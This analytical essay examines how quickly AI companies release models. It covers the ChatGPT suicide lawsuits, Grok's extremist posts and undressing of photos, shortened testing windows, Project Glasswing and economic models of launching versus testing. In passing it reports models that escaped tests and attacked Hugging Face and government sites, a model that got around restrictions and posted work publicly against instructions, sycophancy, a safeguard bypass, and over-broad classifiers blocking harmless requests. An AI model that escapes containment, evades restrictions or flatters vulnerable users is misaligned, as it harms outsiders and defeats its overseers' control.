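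That final check covered dangers such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, but the families complain of a chatbot that formed intimate relationships with vulnerable people, agreed with them too much and did not stop when they spoke of suicide. More weeks spent testing for those dangers would not have revealed this behavior. But OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while," and with more time it might have tested for it.

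The link between the model and each death is harder to establish. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people a week, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people in a group that large will die whatever a chatbot tells them, and others may have found it helpful. But a small flaw in how the model responds to people in crisis would also reach a very large number of them.

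OpenAI denies responsibility in the Raine case. It argued that any harm resulted at least partly from the boy's own misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations were but did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported. Their lawyer told the magazine that the case would put on trial whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race.

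OpenAI also has a legal defence that doesn't depend on what happened in any conversation. Under American law, the strictest liability rules apply to products, not services, and The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service." In a similar case against Character AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, a court treated the chatbot as a product. Whether ChatGPT counts as a product was still unsettled in May 2026.

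In October, OpenAI repeated the argument to a federal court in Florida, in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University. Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* that the company asked the court to dismiss the suits and also denied liability for the criminal use of factual information.

The *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and of strict product liability, under which a maker can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the Raines could win without proving that OpenAI hurried, so a verdict in their favour would not necessarily settle whether more testing would have saved their son.

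The number of cases has grown quickly. Seven more suits followed Raine in November 2025, four of them over suicides, according to The Independent's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. Early in 2026 a San Francisco court put 12 cases under one judge. Five of the first eight were wrongful-death claims, over people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could take years.

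Florida's attorney general also sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, repeating the claim that they rushed GPT-4o's release to beat Google, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Eight more states, including Arizona and West Virginia, sued in October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of deception, alleging that it told parents and the public its products were safe while releasing one after another with too little testing.

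The rulings so far have been about procedure. In April 2026 a federal judge let a suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut continue alongside a related state case, without deciding whether ChatGPT had contributed to the deaths, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The families' cases against OpenAI were still pending on 1 December 2026, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described one of the newest, over the death of a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon.

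### Grok and the decision to have fewer limits

xAI's Grok replies to users in public on Elon Musk's social network, X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." xAI deleted posts and later apologised. It explained that a change to Grok's instructions, in force for about 16 hours, had led it to echo the extremist views of people it was replying to. The new instructions had told Grok to match the tone of a post and not to fear offending people who were politically correct.

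Testing those instructions on a few dozen hostile conversations would probably have revealed the problem. xAI either ran no such test or ran one that missed it. But Musk had long promised a chatbot with fewer restraints than its rivals, so xAI may have accepted much of the risk deliberately.

xAI paid little for the episode. It released its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts, and within a week the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

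The second failure harmed people who had never used Grok. In late December 2025, X let its users edit photographs posted on the network with Grok, and many used it to undress women and children in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

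X first restricted Grok's image-editing feature to paying subscribers. In mid-January it said Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

Testing would have caught the image editor's ability to undress people in photographs, because apps that do this were already a well-known problem. A company that launches an image editor without blocking this use either didn't test for it or decided to launch anyway. A later launch would not have helped much unless the company had also added a safeguard against it.

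The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies' safety practices, ranked xAI seventh, down from fourth, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. xAI's grade covers its practices in general, so it does not measure the damage from either episode.

### How much time testers get

Beyond the individual launches above, there is evidence that companies have shortened testing in general. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety tests from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that testers had six months with GPT-4, and that one person testing a newer model called the change "reckless." Someone who had worked on GPT-4 told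 the Financial Times that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the company's updated Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling severe risks. Automation can speed up a fixed set of tests, but it is less useful for noticing dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

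miclchen put together the testing periods that companies and outside testers have published, with the help of an AI model and some checks by hand. The table shows a selection. METR is an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do by themselves, the UK AI Security Institute is a government body, and SecureBio studies biological risks.

| Model | Release | Time for outside testers |
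|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About seven months from the start of recruiting experts |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About ten weeks for outside experts |
| OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | Six days for METR |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Seven days for METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Three weeks for METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | Three working days for the UK AI Security Institute |
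| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Eight days for SecureBio |

The fall in testing time from months to days partly reflects a change in what was measured. The first two rows cover a broad effort by many experts, while the others cover a single organisation's tests. Companies also test models themselves, and many don't publish how long outsiders had for testing. The table shows no steady decline from late 2024, since GPT-5 had a longer testing period than the models before it.

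Recent testing periods have been short. Under a code of practice that the European Union published in 2025, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests of the gravest risks. METR had three weeks, or about 15 business days, to test GPT-5. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give Anthropic a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long.

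Money and equipment also limit testers. One tester told Axios that checking whether a model could exploit unpublished software flaws would mean buying such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that an AI company had brushed off his concern. Extra weeks would not help much with a test he could not afford.

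Companies have also released models before publishing a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one, despite its promises to governments. A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming." The report appeared about three weeks after the model. xAI took more than a month to publish a card for Grok 4.

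In 2026 OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking but none for the stronger GPT-5.4 Pro, according to *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* ("SOTA" is short for "state of the art"), a post on an online forum. Its writers thought it highly unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk of misuse, and said OpenAI might have tested it privately. A late or missing card does not prove that a company skipped its tests, but outsiders cannot check whether it did during the weeks when most people first try the model.

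In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's new AI safety law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the claim (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

### "As quickly as possible"

Most of this evidence leaves the motives uncertain. A 2026 case, which happened before any public release, comes closer to showing haste itself.

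The New York Times' *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (September 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives because they worried the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security measures.

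Months later, in July, OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environment and attacked other organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Nobody had told the models to do this. OpenAI's systems hacked or tried to breach organisations in about a dozen incidents, and their targets included US government agencies' websites.

The New York Times saw the messages, so this is stronger evidence than the recollections of former staff. OpenAI's spokesperson did not contest the exchange in his published reply. He said the company took security concerns seriously and recognised "a need to move faster" on its security practices. The employees spoke anonymously, and the newspaper is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it disclosed.

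Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI added safeguards afterwards, but its latest model broke through them to reach the internet. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that models escaped from tests. Still, monitoring might have alerted staff sooner, and they could have stopped the tests before the models reached so many targets. The warning, the deadline and the missing precaution were all documented before the harm occurred.

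The incident eventually slowed OpenAI down. In August it delayed a model called Astra because of its hacking abilities, although it said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In late September it paused training of its most advanced models and announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI probably lost more time than it had saved on monitoring.

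California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He called the attack a predictable result of a culture that put growth and fast development above safety, and counted it among 80 known incidents, according to *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*, a Lithuanian report from tv3.lt based on the news agency AFP. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem all leading laboratories face. No court has yet ruled on Bonta's claim.

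Models that can act by themselves can be dangerous even before release. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Axios that release to the public "is just no longer the important barrier for harm," and some testers want outside checks to start during training. Mills (2026), citing more than two dozen sources, reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November some employees feared their companies had models too unsafe ever to release. A company that delays such a model avoids the risks of public use but must still keep the model under control in its own laboratory.

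### Which costs passed and which did not

The largest financial losses associated with these failures were temporary drops in market value. Alphabet lost about $100 billion after Bard's error and about $90 billion after the trouble with Gemini's pictures, but recovered both times. The lasting costs are harder to measure, and most fell on people outside the companies.

| Episode | What the company did and lost | What it could not undo |
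|---|---|---|
| Galactica, 2022 | Closed the website after three days; ridicule | Copies of the weights |
| Gemini's pictures, 2024 | Stopped pictures of people for six months; brief fall in share price | Little beyond the offence |
| AI Overviews, 2024 | Made corrections within weeks; bad press | Any harm to people who followed wrong answers |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Restored the old version within days; public apology | Bad advice that users had already taken |
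| GPT-4o's original release, 2024 | Faces dozens of lawsuits, still undecided | Deaths, if the families' allegations are true |
| Grok's edited photographs, 2025–26 | Restricted the feature after about two weeks; investigations and temporary bans | Sexualised images of people who never agreed to them |
| OpenAI's escaped models, 2026 | Paused training and held back a model; lawsuit by California | Break-ins at other organisations |

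If the families are right about even one of the deaths, that death matters more than all the bad press and paused features in the table. Otherwise, the worst proven harm is probably to the people in Grok's images, who gained nothing from the product and can't remove every copy.

The companies' own losses have been small compared with their growth, and OpenAI sought new money at a high valuation in late 2026 despite the pending lawsuits. Large verdicts could change that, but until courts reach them, a company deciding whether to delay a release by another month has little experience of paying for the harm a hurried release can cause.

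Companies also corrected visible faults much faster than hidden ones. Google acted within days or weeks when thousands of people could laugh at the same picture or pizza recipe. A lonely teenager's conversation with ChatGPT is private, so nobody else may see what is wrong with it until the teenager has died and the family reads it. Testing before release matters most for hidden faults, because public embarrassment will not expose them in time.

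## Can a smaller or slower release teach as much at less risk?

OpenAI argues that testing before release can never be enough, because some faults appear only when people use a model for their own purposes. It also believes that society adapts better to a series of small steps than to one large one. These claims are the basis of iterative deployment and the strongest safety case for releasing a model early. OpenAI adopted these views after a more cautious start.

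### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. A version with 355 million followed in May, and versions with 774 million and 1.5 billion came later. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media.

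OpenAI could not take back a model once people had downloaded it, but releasing the weakest version first let it see what people did with that version before deciding about the next. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, describes the delay as a way to make time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society get used to such models. Solaiman notes that the whole release took nine months, and OpenAI reported finding little evidence of misuse during it.

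Perhaps the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps GPT-2 was never dangerous enough to need one. OpenAI later decided that it had been too careful. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, a jump that a company can only practise for on weak systems.

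OpenAI argues for early release because it now expects steady progress. If each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, any one release can do only limited harm. Users run into faults that testers did not think of, and the company uses what it learns to protect the next model. Governments, schools and employers also get used to the technology while it is still fairly weak. OpenAI had already written in *Our approach to AI safety* that society "must have time to update and adjust" to increasingly capable AI.

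Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history. Fortune (2025) reported his argument that the company's new statement subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Such evidence is hard to get before release, because much of what is known about a model's harms comes from its use. GPT-2's release was also iterative, since OpenAI studied each version's effects before publishing a larger one. OpenAI and its critics could agree on learning from use and still disagree about how many people should get access first.

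The argument also depends on small steps, which a company cannot always arrange. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 tests of hacking skill and estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend. A company can learn little from one model's users about an ability that only the next model has.

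### How many users does it take to find a fault?

Real use has exposed faults that formal tests missed, but finding them seldom took millions of people. Users in Microsoft's trial in India complained about its chatbot months before Bing's outbursts, and some of OpenAI's own testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off. Google's AI Overviews better support OpenAI's case for public release, because a year of trials with volunteers had not prepared Google for questions about eating rocks.

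Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of the numbers. If a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of it appearing at least once in n conversations is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a company has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once in about 3/p conversations. For a fault that occurs in one conversation out of 10,000, that is about 30,000 conversations, or ten each for 3,000 testers. The additional faults revealed by a release to 100 million people would mainly be much rarer than that.

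The calculation assumes that testers behave like the public and that somebody recognises the fault when it appears. At the rate OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, about 150 people in a trial with 100,000 ordinary users would have suicidal conversations with the model each week, while a trial with a few hundred software engineers might include none. Somebody would also have to review the model's answers to notice a fault in them.

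Chosen testers may also keep quiet about what they find. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* notes that auditors may fear losing their early access if they share unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets a model first. Such a board could give access to people whose uses the developer had not thought of.

A more recent case supports OpenAI's claim about testing but weakens the argument for a wide release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work by itself for very long periods. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task, which existing tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole piece of work and can stop it. It then restored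 limited access.

OpenAI presented this as evidence for iterative deployment, but it learned all of this from its own staff, with no public release. Internal use still caused a small harm that OpenAI could not undo. In one case the model posted its work on a public website against instructions, and other people had already seen and used the work by the time OpenAI took it down. Having few users did not keep outsiders safe either, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face that same month.

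### What the alternatives cost

A company that wants to learn from real use without opening a model to everyone has several options, and it can combine them.

| Method | What it limits | Its price |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | The number of people whom a fault can reach | Slower growth, and people who try a rival while they wait |
| Trusted testers | Who can use the model | Testers who may not resemble the public |
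| Capped sessions | How long or how much each person uses it | Less help with long tasks |
| Defenders first | Attackers' access to a dangerous ability | Defenders outside the chosen group also have to wait |
| Weaker model for risky requests | The dangerous ability, whoever is asking | Worse answers to some harmless requests |

Each method protects against only some faults. Microsoft's waiting list for the new Bing, for example, did not prevent the trouble in long conversations, so the company had to cap them at five turns.

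A company can also give access to a small or large group of trusted users. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, OpenAI gives security professionals fuller use of its models' hacking skills after checking who they are. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The paper contrasts this with a small closed group, which makes misuse less likely but leaves the defensive benefit dependent on one company's choice of partners. A broader programme helps more defenders but creates more accounts that an attacker could steal or obtain by lying.

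### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not make the model generally available. Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic instead gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar.

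The partners could check their own products and open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* says more than 40 other organisations got access. The company offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

Outside tests suggest the danger was real. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. Mythos Preview was the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a company's network. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) adds that it succeeded in three of ten attempts, on a network with no active defenders.

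By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the first weeks. Fixing flaws was harder. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, usually volunteers, who had patched 75. Some of the delay was normal, as the industry generally allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to slow down.

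To study the programme's effects, Mosk, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, compared large American firms in it with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the partners more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the partners' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points.

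However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the partners disclosed many more flaws that nobody was attacking, so the study does not show that they suffered fewer attacks. Publishing a flaw can help attackers target computers that nobody has updated, but the study suggests that the extra disclosures gave them little help. Mosk could not see whether users installed the fixes, or how many flaws the firms found but kept private.

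It is also uncertain how much of the gain came from Mythos Preview itself. Epoch AI found strong evidence that the model was much better at writing exploits, but thought the surge in discoveries could partly reflect sudden spending on the search by Anthropic and others. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools the project had used before. If public models could have found many of the same flaws, giving defenders credits for those models would have helped more of them sooner.

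The programme also changed the work of independent researchers, who are paid to find flaws in other companies' software and did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the partners' software reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch and about two and a half times as many in other firms' software, so those firms gained some human attention. Companies in China and Russia could not join the programme, although people in many countries use their products.

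### Was the restriction marketing?

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on a podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Restricting access to Mythos gave Anthropic a lot of publicity, and the company could have arranged the same access quietly. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who thought the claims "overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model. Anthropic had published a 244-page system card, according to *The Deferral Trap*, but readers still had to trust the company's account of its own tests.

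The British institute's results and Epoch AI's do not fit the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic invented the danger. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, which already limited some of its own models' hacking skills to verified users and in August delayed Astra over the same kind of ability. A restriction can protect people and advertise a product at the same time, and nobody outside Anthropic can say which motive weighed more.

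Publicity also helped institutions begin adapting to the model while almost nobody could use it. Mosk notes that Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, warned the heads of the largest American banks about its risks, and Anthropic said other organisations had begun checking their own code with models that were already public. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment, that society needs time to adjust, is therefore an argument for telling people early what a model can do, and a company can do that without giving everyone access.

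### How long should defenders have a head start?

Landolt and colleagues model this decision mathematically in *The Oracle's Gambit*. An AI developer first chooses whether to release a new AI system to defenders and attackers at once, withhold it from both, or give it to defenders a chosen number of weeks early while attackers use the previous generation. A defender and an attacker then compete over a few software flaws for 48 weeks, each taking one action a week.

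The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it, and then wait about nine weeks for all users to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit. Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study it to learn where the flaw was.

The probability that a player completes a step in any week depends on the player's AI system. If that probability is κ, the step takes 1/κ weeks on average, so the expected time for a whole sequence is the sum of 1/κ over its steps. The probabilities that Landolt and colleagues use for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview give the following averages for a single flaw, excluding the attacker's option of studying the patch.

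| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has a working exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (both use Opus 4.6) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better system speeds up the attacker more than the defender, mainly because Mythos Preview's largest improvement was in writing exploits. When only the defender has it, the patch usually comes first. The attacker can still do damage while users install the patch, but less each week.

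The full simulation, in which each side chooses its best moves against the other, supports the same conclusion. When both sides used the same system, upgrading it from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 but barely changed the defender's losses, which fell from 13.8 to 13.2. A loss of 1 is the damage an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed a patch. When the defender had Mythos Preview and the attacker had Opus 4.6, the losses were 9.5 and the attack frequency was 0.26. The gap between the two sides' systems therefore affected losses far more than the capability of a shared system did.

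To account for the benefits lost during a longer head start, Landolt and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount for each week of delay and looked for the length with the best total. They repeated the calculation 150 times for each of four past releases, varying the probabilities slightly each time.

| New system (and the one before it) | Runs in which a head start was the best choice | Median length, with the range of most runs | Reduction in attacks compared with immediate public release |
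|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini (GPT-4o) | 87% | 25 weeks (8–36) | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (o4-mini) | 85% | 19 weeks (9–25) | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Opus 4.5) | 80% | 11 weeks (2–15) | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Opus 4.6) | 95% | 12 weeks (9–15) | 23% |

These results are for one flaw. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview doubles to 24 weeks, or 168 days, the paper's main figure. Real defenders face thousands of flaws at once, so neither number should serve as a timetable. Landolt and colleagues also assumed the cost of delay, setting it at a level where the choice was not obvious. A company that assigned a higher cost to each week would choose a shorter head start.

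The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimate them from published test results while playing five different experts, such as a malware specialist and a compliance officer. The five roles probably share many of the model's mistakes, so the differences between their answers may understate the real uncertainty. The runs in the table vary the probabilities only within the range of those answers. The 95% figure therefore depends on the estimates being roughly right, and it is not the chance that Anthropic made the correct decision.

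The general conclusion is more reliable, because it depends mostly on the defender having more steps to complete, which is true in practice. But the calculation leaves out rival developers, and the head start would end early if one of them released a similar system. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme in June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many companies to have such a system within 6 to 12 months.

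*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends tying a head start to milestones, such as tested patches and protection for widely used open-source software. This seems wiser than a fixed number of weeks, since a head start does little for a maintainer who cannot keep up. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries* (2026), Jim Sherlock of the security firm ProCircular said that firms that patch slowly would end up with "a giant backlog full of good intentions." Anthropic tied its general release to a different milestone, the quality of its safeguards.

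### The general release of Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, an upgrade that only Glasswing partners received at first. Separate AI systems called classifiers check users' requests. When they detect one about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival product, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user.

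Anthropic estimated that its classifiers sent requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions, though biologists and security staff must have encountered this far more often. At first the classifiers rerouted most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones. Anthropic said it had accepted overly broad safeguards to release the stronger model sooner. Much of the burden of the faster release therefore fell on legitimate users, who got worse answers.

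The timing attracted some suspicion. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that the public release came less than three months after Anthropic said no existing safeguards were sufficient. As late as 2 June, the company wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards it needed, and a week later it called them robust enough.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the launch also came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Dianne Na Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was releasing the model because the company felt more confident in its guardrails. The work may have been nearly complete on 2 June, since Anthropic had doubled the staff on it in the month before launch. Outsiders found no universal bypass, meaning one that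 unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, in more than 1,000 hours of paid attempts, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

Three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) described the model as forced offline.

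Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported bypass method more than 99% of the time, but mistook ordinary programming requests for dangerous ones more often than before. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said that weaker public models could find the same flaws and that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to Fable 5. The company had an interest in saying so, though it also reported that government researchers considered its safeguards extremely strong.

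Real use of Fable 5 revealed a fault, which Anthropic could correct because it controlled access to the model. But Amazon was already a Glasswing partner, so Anthropic could have given the same researchers Fable 5 a few weeks earlier and would probably have learned the same thing without cutting off its customers.

Project Glasswing kept Anthropic's best model off general sale for nine weeks, and the suspension made it unavailable for nearly three more. Anthropic also gave away credits, which probably cost it less than their face value. Even so, its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026. Nobody knows how much more it would have earned by releasing the model earlier.

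Anthropic may not have lost much by waiting, because it was short of computing power. At launch it planned to include Fable 5 in ordinary subscriptions for only two weeks, and then to charge extra until it had enough capacity. A developer loses less by waiting when it could not have served all the customers an earlier release would have attracted.

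## When does launching early pay, and for whom?

A company with spare computing power and a close rival has more to lose by waiting than Anthropic did, because it loses sales, and perhaps its place in the market, with every month of testing. *AI Safety and Competition*, by Choi and colleagues, presents one of the most detailed economic models of the choice between launching and waiting, first for a single company and then for two. The examples below use invented numbers, so they cannot show when a real company should launch, but they do show which facts the decision depends on.

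### A company with no rivals

Suppose a company has two periods, say two years, in which to sell a new product. The product may have a dangerous fault, and nobody yet knows whether it does. The company can launch at once, or it can spend the first period testing and launch in the second if the tests find nothing. It can also drop the product. The decision depends on six quantities:

- λ, the chance that the product is unsafe
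- L, the liability, or what the company has to pay if an unsafe product does harm
- D, the total harm that an unsafe product does to society
- C, what users gain from a safe product in one period beyond what they pay
- β, the chance that testing finds the fault in an unsafe product
- δ, the weight of second-period profits compared with first-period profits

All amounts are multiples of one period's profit from selling a safe product. If that profit were $100 million, a liability of 3 would be $300 million.

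A company that launches at once earns profits in both periods if the product is safe. If the product is unsafe, the company pays the liability and withdraws it after one period. On average the company makes

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL.

A company that tests first earns nothing in the first period. In the second it pays the liability only if the product is unsafe and the tests missed the fault, so on average it makes

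δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L].

Suppose the liability is 3, tests find 80% of faults, and both periods count equally (δ = 1). If the product has a 20% chance of being unsafe, launching at once is worth 1.00 on average and testing first is worth 0.68. At 40%, launching at once is worth 0 and testing first 0.36. At 70%, both choices lose money on average, and the company should drop the product.

Testing is worth considering only if β is greater than δ/(1 + δ), which is 50% in this example. The company then launches at once when λ is below

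1 / (1 + [1 − δ(1 − β)]L).

It tests first when λ is above that limit but below

1 / (1 + (1 − β)L),

and it never launches when λ is higher still. In the example, the two limits are 29% and 62.5%.

Society's limits are lower than the company's if the company pays for only a small part of the harm. Suppose that users gain as much as the company does (C = 1) and that an unsafe product does harm of 12. An immediate launch is then best for society only if the chance that the product is unsafe is below 17%, and no launch is best above 45%. Between 17% and 29%, the company launches without testing, although testing first would be better for society. Between 45% and 62.5%, it launches after a clean test, although dropping the product would be better for society. A product with a 50% chance of being unsafe before these tests still has a chance of about 17% after passing them.

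A liability of D/(1 + C), which is 6 here, closes the gap because the company then bears half the harm and keeps half the benefit.

| Who decides | Share of faults that tests find | Launch at once if λ is below | Test first if λ is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with liability of 3 | 80% | 29% | 29% and 62.5% |
| Company with liability of 3 | 60% | 36% | 36% and 45% |
| Company with liability of 3 | 50% or less | 40% | Never |
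| Society, with harm of 12 | 80% | 17% | 17% and 45% |
| Company with liability of 6 | 80% | 17% | 17% and 45% |

If the company's tests find half of the faults or fewer, it launches immediately at risks of up to 40%, because testing no longer reduces liability enough to make up for the lost sales. Above 40%, it abandons products that it would have tested and perhaps sold if it had better tests.

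When tests before release are weak, launching early is more attractive, partly because the launch is itself a test. Choi and colleagues assume that one period of public use reveals for certain whether a product is safe. This is the strongest version of OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment, and it overstates the benefit of early release, because a fault that shows up only in private conversations, or only after years of use, could go unnoticed in the first period. If later profits count double (δ = 2), perhaps because the market is growing, the company in the example launches at once at risks of up to 36% instead of 29%, since it gains more from learning whether the product is safe before the second period.

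The case for launching early also depends on the company being able to withdraw the product, which it cannot do with downloadable weights. If it had to pay the liability in both periods, it would launch immediately only below about 16%.

### A rival that might launch first

Now suppose a second company is developing a similar product. If both companies sell in the same period, each normally gets half of the market and half of the liability. But a company that launched alone in the first period, with a product that proved safe, keeps a share k of at least 50% when its rival arrives. At 50%, going first brings no lasting gain, and a higher k means a stronger first-mover advantage.

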